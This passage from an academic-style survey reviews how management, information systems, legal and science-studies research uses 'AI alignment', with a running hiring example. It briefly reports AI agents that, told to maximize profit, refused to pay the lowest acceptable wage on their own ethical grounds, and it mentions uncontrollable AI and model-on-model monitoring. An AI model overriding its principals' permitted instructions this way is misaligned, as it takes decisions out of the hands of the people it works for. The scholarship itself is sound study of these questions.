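Ghasemaghaei presented 349 employees with a scenario about a hiring decision. The firm's stated policy either put performance first or promised diversity and inclusion. When the AI's recommendation contradicted the policy, employees were more likely to feel that the firm had broken its psychological contract, meaning the unwritten promises that employees believe an employer has made. This lowered their trust in the AI system's integrity, and they relied less on its recommendation. Trust in integrity is separate from trust in ability, so an employee might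 believe that the software is good at spotting strong performers and still reject its advice because it conflicts with the firm's values.

Employees' reactions also depended on how opaque they thought AI was. Among those who thought it less opaque, trust was more likely to lead to reliance, but a broken promise also provoked a stronger negative response. This may be because people who think they understand a system find it harder to excuse a contradiction as a technical quirk. In a more tentative follow-up analysis, Ghasemaghaei found that a contradiction caused more backlash when the firm's message appealed to values. Employees reported their sense of breach and their trust in response to the same scenario, so the order of the two rests partly on theory.

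Zwass (2026), in the *Editorial Introduction* to the same journal issue, described alignment between an organization's stated policies and its AI's recommendations as a principal challenge for organizations that rely on AI. This challenge resembles the technical alignment problem, because the system does something other than what someone said they wanted. But a company can remove the inconsistency by changing either its policies or its AI. If the hiring company dropped its promise of equal treatment, its Talk would match its Walk even though the model would still copy past recruiters.

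Employees also have to notice the inconsistency before they can react to it. Past recruiters hired one group at three times the rate of the other, so a model that reproduces those proportions draws three-quarters of its recommendations from the favored group. An employee who sees ten recommendations should expect seven or eight from that group. But a model that treated the groups alike would still recommend seven or more from that group about 17 percent of the time, so the employee could easily miss the bias or suspect it where there is none.

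Ghasemaghaei recommended keeping Talk and Walk consistent and managing what employees expect to understand about AI. Other researchers have studied how to make a model reflect a company's values. *Evaluating Intra-Firm LLM Alignment Strategies in Business Contexts* (2025) argues that companies should deliberately align AI assistants with their objectives and values, because the perspectives assistants carry can influence decisions, collaboration and culture. *From Code to Culture* (2025) reports four studies with a large German manufacturer on how to engineer language models to reflect corporate values, and on how such models shape employees' attitudes and behavior. A company could thus use an aligned assistant to change employees' attitudes and behavior as well as to help them, so it matters whether employees had a say in choosing the values.

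### Fit with clinical work

Marvin Böhmker's dissertation *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Organizational Contexts*, published in Göttingen in March 2025, used "AI alignment" to mean fitting AI to an organization's specific requirements. The dissertation concerns software that processes medical texts. Böhmker drew on research into strategic alignment, the older IS sense of the word, and so connected two uses that had little in common, but cautioned that older findings might not apply directly to AI because the technology keeps changing.

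Hospitals show why organizational fit matters. According to research that Böhmker cites, health professionals spend about two hours on documentation for every hour with patients, and about 70 percent of medical information is free text that hospital computer systems can't process directly. In a nine-hour day, that leaves three hours for patients. A program that made documentation twice as fast would raise this to four and a half hours. But if staff then had to copy its output into the hospital's records by hand, that could use up all the time gained, however accurate the program was.

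This is a realistic concern, because hospital record systems often lack the interfaces that a new program needs. Hospitals also face strict regulation, and an error can kill a patient. Böhmker's dissertation combines four studies of these problems:

- a review of research on teams of people and AI, which distinguishes three roles that AI can play in them
- a classification of what hospitals should consider before they integrate language software
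- the design and validation of a language system for health professionals
- experiments on how prior information and visual guidance affect people's ability to find errors in an AI's work

Part of the research took place in AuMEDa, a project that introduced into clinical care a working system for extracting information from medical documents. According to the publisher's summary of *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Organizational Contexts*, misaligned AI can lead to a loss of knowledge or to dissatisfied employees.

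A machine-learning researcher would usually look for misalignment in a program's objective rather than in its fit with the organization. Suppose one program extracts every diagnosis correctly, but in a format that the hospital's records can't accept. It is misaligned in Böhmker's sense, although nothing is wrong with its objective. Suppose another program fits smoothly into everyone's routine, but has learned from old records to choose the billing codes that bring in the most money. Staff and managers might be content with it. Böhmker's approach could catch this fault, since it covers fairness, accountability and error detection, but defining alignment as fit doesn't direct attention to it.

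### The case for replacing the technical problem

Organizational fit is the only one of these three senses that replaces the technical problem. Saffarizadeh et al. and Ghasemaghaei keep part of that problem by asking whose goals or which policy a system follows, but they measure how people react rather than how well the system pursues its goal.

A good practical argument supports the replacement. A company that adopts a language model usually starts from one that another company has trained, and it may have little influence over that training. It can still decide which tasks to give the model, who checks the results and how the output reaches other systems. Böhmker also cites studies in which AI eroded an organization's knowledge, gave employees opportunities to manipulate it to their own advantage, or lowered the performance of individuals and groups. A better training objective might not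 have prevented these problems.

In *Ethical management of human-AI interaction*, Heyder, Passlack and Posegga (2023) criticized IS researchers for often studying algorithms, and properties such as fairness and explainability, without explicitly considering how people act. They argued that to align AI with human values, managers must attend to both the AI and the people who use it, and combine duty ethics with virtue ethics. Duty ethics provides principles and guidelines for designing AI and for the employees who use it, while virtue ethics concerns the moral values that lead people to behave well of their own accord.

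The hiring company could appeal to duty by adopting a rule that nobody may reject an applicant on the model's score alone. But a recruiter can obey the rule by glancing at each application and confirming the score, so the rule works only if the recruiter also cares about treating applicants fairly. Heyder and colleagues described this side of the task as aligning human values with AI, which reverses the usual direction. Han and Nikou had similarly asked people in 2021 to become better examples for AI to learn from.

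Heyder and colleagues used sociomateriality to explain how rules, people and software affect one another. This approach draws on actor-network theory and studies how people and technology combine in everyday practices. In its weak form, people and AI influence each other but keep their own properties. On this view, a manager who sets a good example may change how recruiters behave without changing what they believe is right, so they may return to old habits when the manager leaves. In its strong form, people and technology take shape only through their relationship, so the manager's example and daily work with an AI model can change recruiters' values as well. If the strong form is correct, the company also has to consider how years of working with the model will change what recruiters see as a good applicant.

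Heyder and colleagues built their framework from earlier literature and used it to derive seven directions for future research. They did not test whether cultivating employees' virtues leads to fairer decisions.

These arguments show that organizations need research on integration and management. They give less support for calling that research AI alignment, since IS scholars could describe most of it as organizational fit. If it is called alignment, the hospital with the billing program might conclude from a good fit that its software pursues the right goal.

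### Language models as agents

Some IS scholars applied the technical alignment problem to organizations. Kaltenpoth and Müller (2025), in *Getting in Contract with Large Language Models*, defined the problem as a difference between an AI system's observed behavior and what its designers intended or its users expected. They wanted models to be helpful, honest and harmless, a standard from machine-learning research. Their examples of failure included lawyers sanctioned for citing cases that a model had invented, and they noted that customers usually blame the company when a chatbot goes wrong.

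Kaltenpoth and Müller took up Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's comparison between AI objectives and contracts, and used agency theory to organize what a company can do when its agent is a language model. Before adoption, the company faces hidden characteristics because it can't see what the model learned in training, like someone buying a used car whose quality only the seller knows. After adoption, it faces hidden actions because it can't fully observe or predict what the model does.

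| Stage of adoption | What the company can't easily see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing data | errors and bias in large datasets | read the documentation, use examples that people have checked, analyze the data |
| Selecting a model | what the model learned in its original training | compare published test results, run its own tests, try prompts that may provoke failures |
| Training and evaluation | what further training changes inside the model | use RLHF, train on good examples, supply documents to answer from, test again |
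| Deployment | how the model behaves in use | have another model supervise it, check facts and offensive language, control how it generates answers |

In agency theory terms, published test results are signals, the company's own tests are screening, RLHF resembles a bonus, and supervision after deployment is monitoring.

One of Kaltenpoth and Müller's examples is relevant to the hiring company. In 2022 someone asked ChatGPT for a program that judges from race and gender whether a person would be a good scientist, and the program selected white men. The company could try similar prompts on every model it considers, but such tests mainly catch frequent faults. If a model fails on 5 percent of prompts, 100 independent tests have a better than 99 percent chance of revealing the fault, but they have only about a 1 percent chance of revealing one that occurs once in 10,000 prompts. The company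 would therefore also need to monitor the model in use.

Kaltenpoth and Müller were surprised to find little work on supervising one model with another. They drew on existing reviews instead of searching for individual studies, so the reviews may have missed such work. They presented their framework as a first version and did not test it in a company.

The comparison with contracts also leaves some doubt about who the agent is. A company that sells a language model may have an interest in hiding its defects, as the seller of a used car does. The model gains nothing from the sale, so a published test result is a signal from the vendor, which may have picked the tests on which its model does well. The buyer then has an ordinary agency problem with the vendor, in addition to any problem with the model.

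Kaltenpoth and Müller found no agency problem directly related to alignment in the first stage of adoption, when a company defines its business problem, though they considered this stage essential for all later alignment decisions. But the hiring company made its mistake at this stage, when it asked for a prediction of what recruiters would decide.

Motnikar, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations*, also treated value alignment as the problem, but looked for failures in a system already in use. From 16,908 conversation logs from the chatbot of a major European employment service, they identified 593 ethically sensitive answers. They worked out which values were at stake from the answers themselves, using a classification of values from an international standard for ethical IT design, rather than checking the answers against a general list of principles. They found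 nine core values and 32 kinds of misalignment that negatively affected users. This method can reveal failures even when users trust a chatbot and it fits the organization's routines, but the number of kinds doesn't indicate how often users encountered a misalignment.

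## Management research since 2022 on accountability, coordination and agency

Some management scholars now use "alignment" for the match between who is accountable for an AI system's harms, such as a chatbot's harmful answers, and who can prevent them. Others use it for the way people and AI learn to work together. A third line of research, with contributions from economists and law professors, extends agency theory from employees and executives to AI systems. Its use of "alignment" is the closest to the machine-learning meaning.

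### Control and accountability

In *Taming artificial intelligence*, published in Academy of Management Review, a leading journal of management theory, Grote, Parker and Crowston (2026) argued that organizations can reduce the risks of AI by aligning control with accountability. They say people have control when they understand what is happening and can influence it in predictable ways. People are accountable when they have to explain and justify their conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences, such as an employer, a regulator or a court. When control and accountability are aligned, the people who are able to prevent harm also have a reason to do so.

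Misalignment occurs when a person is accountable without having control, or has control without being accountable. The two forms occur together when the people in control pass accountability to someone who has no control.

One of Grote and colleagues' examples is the Boeing 737 Max crashes, in which pilots were unable to override flawed software. The pilots were responsible for the safety of the flight but lacked the control to ensure it. Grote and colleagues added that business interests can outweigh concern for how people and technology interact. The people who designed and approved the software had much more control over it than the pilots did, so the case may also involve control without accountability, depending on how far those people had to answer for their decisions.

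Their first proposition is that the better control and accountability are aligned during development and use, the more developers and users will be able and motivated to get the results they want from AI and avoid the ones they don't. For example, if the hiring company buys its model from a vendor, a recruiter may have to justify every rejection without being able to see why the model gave a low score. The vendor's developers choose the training data but may never hear from a rejected applicant.

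AI makes this harder to fix than it was in older technologies. Some systems keep changing as people use them, complex models are difficult even for their developers to understand, and several companies may have supplied the data, the model and the interface. Grote and colleagues therefore assign accountability according to how far a system can act and adapt on its own:

| The system's capacity to act and adapt | Who controls the outcomes | Who should be accountable for them | In the hiring case |
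|---|---|---|---|
| Low, as in a simple model | users, if they can understand the system and make the final decision | users | a recruiter sees why an applicant scored badly and can overrule the score |
| Medium, as in a complex model that has stopped learning | developers in part, by limiting how people use it, and users in part at best | developers | the vendor restricts the model to jobs on which it has tested it |
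| High, as in a deep neural network that keeps learning | developers in part, through intensive testing and monitoring | developers, or their senior managers if the developers can't establish even partial control | the vendor monitors the rankings and suspends the model if they change unexpectedly |

Developers can regain some control by setting an "operating envelope", the conditions under which a system may act. If they trained a face recognition system only on well-lit photographs, they could stop it from making decisions about any others.

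No firm can work out this division alone, so Grote and colleagues proposed that developers, users and their managers negotiate it when they first define the problem and revisit it throughout the system's life. They favored decentralized governance, in which the participants agree on the rules together. They also wanted the negotiations to be integrative, meaning the parties look for joint gains instead of treating one side's gain as the other's loss.

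Suppose the vendor could make its model's scores understandable for $20,000, and doing so would save the hiring company $50,000 in bad decisions. A vendor that isn't accountable for those decisions has no reason to spend the money. If the company pays the vendor $30,000 to do it, the vendor gains $10,000, the company gains $20,000, and the recruiters get the control that their accountability requires.

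According to Grote and colleagues, such agreements are more likely when the parties share information, try to see the problem from one another's position, and accept accountability as a common norm. They described a company developing an AI hiring tool, where tensions arose after data scientists asked managers and employees for performance assessments. The human resources team explained each side's concerns to the other and introduced a company-wide standard for evaluating performance, to give the data scientists suitable data. The company would need such assessments to train its model on how well people do the job rather than on recruiters' past choices.

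Negotiation can also fail. In a dispute over Tesla's Autopilot driving system, the American road safety regulator struggled to learn exactly how the system worked. Grote and colleagues hoped that a shared norm of accountability would make powerful companies more willing to give up some control, but this is the least secure part of their theory, because such a company may gain more by refusing. The people an AI system makes decisions about also have no direct part in the negotiations. Grote and colleagues considered these people's interests only by assuming that they benefit when the other parties manage risks well. The vendor and the hiring company could therefore reach an agreement that suits them both but leaves applicants worse off. Grote and colleagues left the theory's six propositions for others to test.

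In this theory, alignment is a relationship between the control and the accountability people have in their jobs, not between an AI system's objective and what someone wants. The hiring model could copy past recruiters even if everyone involved had matching control and accountability. But how the two are assigned affects how long such a fault lasts, because someone needs both the means and a reason to correct it.

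### Learning to work together

A division of responsibilities that works at first may stop working when the tasks change. In *Syncing Minds and Machines*, published in the same journal in 2026, Lu and Yan introduced "hybrid cognitive alignment", a compatibility between people and AI that lets each anticipate and adapt to the other. Managers can't simply design it in advance, because it emerges as people and AI work together. A 2026 press release from Yan's university, Stevens Institute of Technology, titled *For Humans and AI to Work Well together*, describes it as the gradual development of shared expectations about what the AI is for, how people should use it and when human judgment should come first.

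Yan argued that companies usually blame a failed AI project on technology that is either too weak or too powerful to trust, and overlook the possibility that people and machines have incompatible understandings of their tasks and roles. High-frequency trading algorithms, for example, can spot opportunities quickly but may misread a sudden change in government policy. In medicine, a system trained on millions of scans may detect a cancer that a physician misses, but the physician knows more about the patient's history. Users who don't know these limits may trust the system too much or waste time working around it.

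Lu and Yan separated taskwork, the job itself, from teamwork, the way the partners coordinate. They then distinguished four types of AI, each with its own pathway to alignment. The names suggest the following possibilities in hiring:

| Type of AI | Form of alignment | What it might look like in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-like | instrumental | a recruiter learns which searches a filter is good for |
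| Assistant-like | contextualized | a recruiter explains a vacancy to a language model, which tailors its suggestions |
| Rigid-teammate-like | prescribed | software screens every application by fixed rules, and recruiters plan their own work around it |
| Teammate-like | reciprocal | the system adjusts to recruiters' corrections while they learn when to rely on it |

The pathway depends on the technology as well as on experience. Lu and Yan treated an AI system's material properties and its repeated exchanges with people as separate influences on coordination. Recruiters presumably could not reach reciprocal alignment with software that never adapts, however much training they received. Yan advised companies to give teams time and training, and advised developers to make a system's abilities and limits clear.

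Lu and Yan intended this theory partly to explain why earlier studies disagreed about how well people and AI perform together. *Organizing across cognitive asymmetry in human–AI collaboration*, a field study of professional perfume creation, found that perfumers' collaboration with generative AI is complicated because they rely on tacit, bodily knowledge, while the AI relies on knowledge that people have already put into words or data. The study supports the idea that people and AI represent a task differently, but it doesn't test the four pathways.

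Lu and Yan's proposal, hybrid cognitive alignment, resembles bidirectional human-AI alignment in HCI because both involve mutual adaptation. But hybrid cognitive alignment is mainly about coordination, and a person and an AI system can coordinate well toward a bad goal. For example, a recruiter and a model might predict each other's choices very well because both sets of choices favor the same group of applicants.

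### Direct and social goals

Research on agency starts from the goal an AI system pursues. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom*, described AI alignment as a problem of delegation and asked who the principal is. In direct alignment, an AI system pursues its operator's goals, whatever the effects on other people. In social alignment, it pursues society's goals and takes into account everyone it affects.

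Direct alignment can fail at three steps. The operator may misjudge what they want or fail to convey it to the system, or the system may not turn the goal into the right actions. In one example, Ted leaves race out of the training data for his résumé-screening software, but the software infers race from other details. This is a failure of direct alignment because Ted wanted to avoid racial bias.

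In another example, Mark builds software that recommends posts on a social network and gives it the goal of keeping users engaged. It succeeds but increases political polarization. If Mark doesn't care, the system is directly aligned but socially misaligned. If he is dismayed, direct alignment has failed too, because the goal he gave the system was narrower than what he wanted. The software and its effects are the same in both cases, so examining the system alone can't show whether it is directly aligned.

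The difference between the two kinds of alignment lies in externalities, which are effects on people who haven't agreed to them and receive no compensation. Korinek and Balwit did not think a socially aligned system had to avoid all harmful externalities. Society might accept an AI system that displaces some jobs if its benefits are large enough. But this requires some way of establishing what society prefers. Suppose three groups rank three hiring models:

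- Managers prefer the most accurate model, then the easiest to use, then the most transparent.
- Recruiters prefer the easiest to use, then the most transparent, then the most accurate.
- Applicants prefer the most transparent, then the most accurate, then the easiest to use.

With one vote per group, the most accurate model beats the easiest to use by two votes to one, the easiest to use beats the most transparent, and the most transparent beats the most accurate. These results form a cycle, so no model beats both of the others. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, under some reasonable conditions, no method of combining people's preferences can always avoid such cycles unless one person decides everything.

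Korinek and Balwit concluded that a system should at least follow the rankings that people broadly agree on. For example, all three groups might prefer any of these models to one that rejects applicants because of their race. A system that contradicts such a ranking is socially misaligned. Where people disagree, society needs laws, norms and other forms of governance to decide. This view is compatible with the criticism by Dobbe and colleagues that a machine can't learn a standard people haven't agreed on.

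### When the company is the agent

A company that develops AI can itself drift from the goal its founders set. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board, whose duty was to benefit humanity, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but investors including Microsoft put pressure on the board, and Altman returned about a week later. In response, Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, asked in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023) what AI safety and corporate governance could teach each other.

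Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) summarizes Tallarita's five lessons. A company that is serious about a social purpose has to limit the power of both investors and executives. Even with an inventive structure, it will struggle to contain the profit motive, which the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call "amoral drift". Directors need both independence from investors and reasons to pursue the social goal. Private governance is most likely to work if companies can make safety profitable. Boards also need "cognitive distance", meaning members who see the risks of AI differently from the people developing it.

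These are familiar agency problems, with the company as the agent and society as the principal. Writing a better goal into the company's charter doesn't solve them, because people can take their skills elsewhere. In a review of the article for Jotwell, an online law journal, Matteo Gatti recounted Tallarita's point that Microsoft's plan to hire Altman was like buying OpenAI without paying its shareholders. Investors would also tend to prefer companies that leave more room for profit. *Artificial Intelligence*, a later survey in the Harvard Law Review, adds that limiting shareholders' power may not be enough at OpenAI or Anthropic, because other parties with large stakes in future profits can also push for profit.

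Tallarita also argued that the comparison fails if an AI system becomes uncontrollable. Because contracts are incomplete, corporate governance gives someone the right to decide what happens to a company's assets when something unforeseen occurs, such as the right to close a factory that becomes dangerous. A right to switch off an uncontrollable AI system would be worthless, so he wanted governments to impose controls like those on nuclear proliferation. His warning concerns possible future systems, not the hiring model, which its owner can turn off. The dispute at OpenAI is evidence of how investors and employees can defeat a board, but not of how an AI system would behave.

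### A firm's values as a formula

In *Aligning AI Decision-Making with Organizational Values*, Joshua Foster and Shannon Rawski of Ivey Business School in Canada tried to solve the agency problem inside a firm by giving an AI manager the firm's own preferences. Because people design an AI agent's preferences, the agent could in principle be a perfect substitute for the principal. They used this idea to reinterpret the three parts of agency costs. Monitoring becomes an audit of the system's logic, the cost of designing the right preferences replaces bonding costs, and the residual loss comes from errors in transferring the firm's values to the system rather than from the agent's self-interest.

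They represented those values by a utility function:

U = (aS^ρ + bE^ρ + cC^ρ + dP^ρ)^(1/ρ)

S is the firm's profit, E is what employees earn above the lowest pay they would accept, C is the benefit to customers beyond the price they pay, and P is the benefit to the public. The weights a, b, c and d add up to 1 and show how much the firm cares about each group. The number ρ determines how easily a gain for one group offsets a loss to another.

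Suppose an AI manager has to choose between two wages:

| | Low wage | Higher wage |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders (S) | 100 | 64 |
| Employees (E) | 0 | 36 |
| Customers (C) | 16 | 16 |
| Public (P) | 4 | 4 |

A firm that cares only about profit has a = 1 and the other weights at 0, so U is 100 for the low wage and 64 for the higher one. Now suppose a firm gives each group a weight of 0.25 and sets ρ at 0.5, which means taking square roots and then squaring the result:

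- Low wage: (0.25 × (10 + 0 + 4 + 2))² = 4² = 16
- Higher wage: (0.25 × (8 + 6 + 4 + 2))² = 5² = 25

This firm prefers the higher wage. If ρ were 1, U would be 30 in both cases, because a dollar would count equally whoever received it. A lower ρ favors options that leave no group with very little.

Foster and Rawski tested whether a language model could adopt such preferences. They gave a small version of Llama 3.1, an openly available model, 1,000 invented decisions about wages, prices or public benefits, each with two to five options, and estimated the weights that best explained its choices. They first gave it no information about the firm, and then told it what kind of firm it worked for. Finally, they trained separate versions on 10,000 decisions each by direct preference optimization, a method that makes a model more likely to produce preferred answers than rejected ones. These were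 the estimated weights, with the intended ones in brackets:

| Version of the model | Shareholders | Employees | Customers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information about the firm | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Told that the firm maximizes profit | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Trained to maximize profit | 0.73 (1.00) | 0.27 (0) | 0.00 (0) | 0.00 (0) |
| Trained to treat all groups equally | 0.23 (0.25) | 0.29 (0.25) | 0.31 (0.25) | 0.18 (0.25) |
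| Trained for a nonprofit | 0.14 (0) | 0.24 (0.40) | 0.35 (0.40) | 0.27 (0.20) |

Instructions changed the model's choices, and training usually brought them closer to the firm's preferences. Foster and Rawski had predicted that the trained models' weights would be statistically indistinguishable from the intended ones, but eight of the twelve differed significantly. In the nonprofit version, training moved the weight on employees away from its target, from 0.38 to 0.24. The models were imperfect substitutes for the principal, even in an artificial setting that gave exact figures for how each option affected each group.

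Real firms rarely have such figures and may not know their own weights. Foster and Rawski acknowledged that an organization's values often emerge from disputes and change over time. A formula could make those disputes more open by giving people specific weights to argue about, but somebody still has to decide who takes part. The hiring company's applicants, for example, aren't shareholders, employees or customers, so unless the company adds a term for them, they count only as members of the public.

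*Whose Alignment*, a 2026 machine-learning paper, tested whether models reproduced real organizations' decision policies and not just their conclusions. For decisions on the right to a fair trial under the European Convention on Human Rights, models that followed the policy more closely also predicted the outcomes more accurately (a correlation of 0.85). In consumer credit, the correlation was only 0.15 and not statistically significant. Stating the past policy explicitly helped poorly aligned models in the human rights cases but had inconsistent effects in the credit cases. A method that works for one organization may therefore fail for another. The hiring company also needs to correct its past decisions, not reproduce them faithfully.

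### Is an AI agent like an employee?

Agency theorists developed their remedies for people, who have something to gain or lose. As Foster put it in Ivey Business School's *Values and influences* (2026), "You can't pay the (AI) model to care." A recruiter with a reputation for treating applicants unfairly may struggle to find another job, and a court can order the recruiter to pay damages. Neither threat works on a model, because it has no career to protect and no money of its own.

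In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2025) made a similar argument about AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Kolt warned that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not work on systems that make decisions people can't interpret, very quickly and on a large scale. A reviewer who needed five minutes to check how the hiring model treated one applicant could check 96 decisions in an eight-hour day. If the model ranked 10,000 applicants a day, the company would need more than 100 reviewers to check them all.

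The cause of the problem may also differ. Emory University's *When AI Follows the Rules but Misses the Point* contrasts employees who serve themselves with AI that follows its assigned objective too literally. This describes the hiring model well, but not every AI system. When Foster told AI agents to maximize profit and let them choose from several wages, any of which employees would accept, they declined to pay the lowest on ethical grounds. They acted more like employees with their own opinions than like AI that follows its objective too literally. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) attributes part of this unpredictability to incomplete reward functions, which leave people unsure what a system is optimizing.

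Defenders of the comparison reply that it never depended on wages. Korinek and Balwit conceded that paying a person and programming a machine look very different, but saw a deeper equivalence. Employers use incentives to work around a dislike of hard work that they can't remove, just as programmers have to work around the limits of the software they inherit. People also sometimes change one another's goals, as when parents teach their children values or managers inspire their staff. On this view, pay and training are both ways of getting an agent to act as the principal wants.

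Weitzel, in *AI Governance as Corporate Governance*, argued that corporate theorists had studied alignment for a century under other names. They discuss alignment with a user in terms of agency costs, and alignment with society in terms of corporate purpose. sphelps, in the Substack post *From Social Brains to Agent Societies*, proposed treating AI alignment as a problem of incentive design, with rewards and penalties like those in a contractor's agreement. This can work only if the AI system already has a goal that the reward helps it achieve, and the designers know what that goal is.

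The equivalence Korinek and Balwit described convincingly captures what the principal wants, but it doesn't show that the same remedies will work. An employer can raise a recruiter's bonus without changing the recruiter's character, whereas retraining changes the agent itself. Foster warned that a model trained to care more about profit may also become more callous toward people. He and Rawski had explored this with a moral dilemma and a personality questionnaire, and considered the results preliminary. According to Ivey Business School, he advises firms to keep a copy of the original model so they can check for unintended changes.

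Incentives, reputation and liability can still influence the people behind a model. If a court made the vendor pay for the $50,000 in bad decisions, the vendor would have a reason to spend $20,000 on preventing them. Kaltenpoth and Müller's framework left it unclear whether the agent was the model or the company selling it. Liability avoids this difficulty because the law would apply to the company. But liability works only if someone can trace the harm to the vendor and the vendor knows how to correct the model.

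Agency theory and law can also help people decide what to ask before they delegate. Kolt considered a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months. The user must decide which methods the agent may use, when it must report back or ask for permission, and whether it may pass tasks to other agents. The user must also know who will be liable if the agent causes harm. An employer would have to settle the same questions with a human agent, but a bonus or the threat of dismissal would help enforce the answers only with the human.

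## Science and technology studies since 2022 as critic and student of alignment

STS scholars have spent decades observing how scientists find money, recruit allies and decide what counts as knowledge. Since 2022, a few researchers have studied the people who work on AI alignment in the same way. Others have argued that alignment researchers define their problem too narrowly, treating it as purely technical when it is also about power. Many of these critics are philosophers or computer scientists who borrow from STS but work outside it.

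### The alignment community as an object of study

Shazeda Ahmed trained in information studies and does research that draws on STS, according to the podcast Computer Says Maybe. In 2022, Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton began studying how the field of AI safety, which includes alignment, sustains itself. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) described the people in this field as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge.

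To find out who did this work, they started with the grants of the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. They then analyzed four kinds of activity. Ahmed presented the results at a Stanford workshop in November 2023, which Valenzuela and Harding (2024) summarized in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*:

- Online community-building takes place on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, and through careers advice from organizations such as 80,000 Hours. The Alignment Forum accepts contributions only from people whom its moderators consider experts, so it partly takes the place of a journal.
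- Forecasting, on platforms such as Metaculus, gives people a reason to work on safety. It also helps to recruit researchers, especially when AI progresses faster than forecasters expected.
- Research comes mostly from AI companies and from nonprofits with funding from effective altruists, increasingly in collaboration with universities.
- Prize competitions offer large sums to attract AI researchers from outside the community. Ahmed thought they mattered less than the other three activities.

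In a second project, the team asked alignment researchers what their work involved and how they could tell whether they were making progress. The researchers did not agree on how to measure it.

Ahmed discussed the community's funding in an interview on the philosophy podcast Overthink (*Episode 101*). The community was not very big in 2022, but philanthropies and individual technology billionaires gave it a lot of money, and many people worked for it unpaid. The Future Fund closed after Bankman-Fried's company went bankrupt, but the community survived. Its money also reached universities through more traditional channels, including grants of about $20 million through the National Science Foundation. Much of the research appeared on forums without peer review, and people built on one another's posts very quickly because they considered the problem urgent.

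The field had close ties to effective altruism. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with the money and time they have, and many are also longtermists, who give great moral weight to people in the distant future. Ahmed found that people entering the field tended to read the same few books, such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and to come from computer science, mathematics, physics or philosophy. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), which is not by critics of the field, also describes effective altruism as a heavy influence on it. Most of the people Ahmed interviewed were earnest, but not all were effective altruists or longtermists. Ahmed also met people who wore the movement's merchandise but said they only liked the community.

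Ahmed both studies and criticizes the field. 80,000 Hours had recommended careers in AI safety partly because so few people worked on it, and Ahmed argued that this was no longer true. Ahmed also wanted the field's leading figures to say publicly what society would lose if they were wrong. The study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* that had a critical purpose. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) quotes its editors as saying that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists appear to limit what people can publish in mainstream computer science.

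Research of this kind can explain how a community recruits and keeps its members, but it cannot show whether their claims about AI are true. Joan Fujimura found a similar combination of money, standard methods and enthusiasm in cancer research. Many scientists joined that bandwagon mainly because others had, but their reasons for joining did not make the theory of oncogenes false.

Someone posted the paper's abstract and introduction on LessWrong, one of the forums in the study, where they drew only three comments. One reader found the text hard to follow and couldn't identify the main point, the poster explained that someone else had written it, and the third comment was about formatting.

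*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) gives a more substantial reply. It accepts that a small, close-knit group that relies on trust and reputation risks becoming a monoculture, and it proposes a code of research conduct to prevent this. Researchers would have to share their materials publicly, document their work and disclose the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Outsiders could then check the community's claims.

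The forums also have advantages. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers who built their own intellectual world escaped academia's baggage, though they may also have lost some of its strengths. Peer review can take longer than the time between model releases, and anyone can read and criticize a forum post. But the readers most likely to comment share the writer's assumptions.

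Jascha Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on the idea that AI threatens human existence and found many bold claims with little support, according to Human-IST's *AI going rogue?* (2026). But they took the papers from Scopus and Web of Science, two academic databases. If Ahmed and colleagues are right about where the community publishes, such a search would miss much of its work, perhaps including its best arguments.

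### Whether a technical agenda can suffice

By 2023, AI companies said they were investing heavily in AI safety, even as they cut the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing systems. The British government had just put £100 million into a taskforce on large AI models. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a sociologist, responded in *Science* with *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023). They argued that the prevailing technical agenda could not adequately answer critical questions about AI, and that only a sociotechnical approach could truly limit its dangers. Such an approach treats a technology and the people, rules and institutions around it as one system.

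Lazar gave a reason for this when he opened the Stanford workshop, saying that safety is a normative goal, meaning that someone has to decide what ought to count as safe. He thought the best hope of setting such goals well was to combine deep technical work with an equally good understanding of how technology interacts with incentives and power. In the hiring case, a perfect training method would make the model follow whatever objective the company chose, but it would not show whether the company should make that choice alone, whether rejected applicants should be able to appeal, or whether competition would tempt the vendor to sell the model before testing it.

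Technical researchers can reply that choosing values democratically doesn't help if nobody knows how to make a system follow them. Suppose managers, recruiters and applicants agree that a hiring model should ignore gaps in employment. If other details in a résumé reveal the gaps, and the developers don't know how to stop the model from using those details, the agreement won't change how it treats applicants.

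A simple calculation shows how much each side has established. Suppose people have a 60 percent chance of choosing an acceptable goal, and developers have a 50 percent chance of getting the system to follow whatever goal people choose. If the two are independent, the chance of success is

0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3

Perfect technical work alone would raise this to 0.6, and perfect deliberation alone would raise it to 0.5. Lazar and Nelson are therefore right that a technical agenda can't suffice, but by the same calculation it is necessary. They can accept this, since a sociotechnical approach includes technical work.

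The calculation treats every failure as equally bad and therefore leaves out one of the critics' worries. A system that reliably follows a harmful goal may do more damage than one that follows it erratically, so the value of better technical control depends on who exercises it.

### Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

A more detailed criticism concerns RLHF, the method of training models on human preferences. People who use RLHF often describe an aligned model as helpful, honest and harmless. Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic proposed these criteria in 2021, two years after Askell called for social scientists to join AI safety research. They chose the criteria partly because they were "simple and memorable", and warned that the criteria were somewhat subjective.

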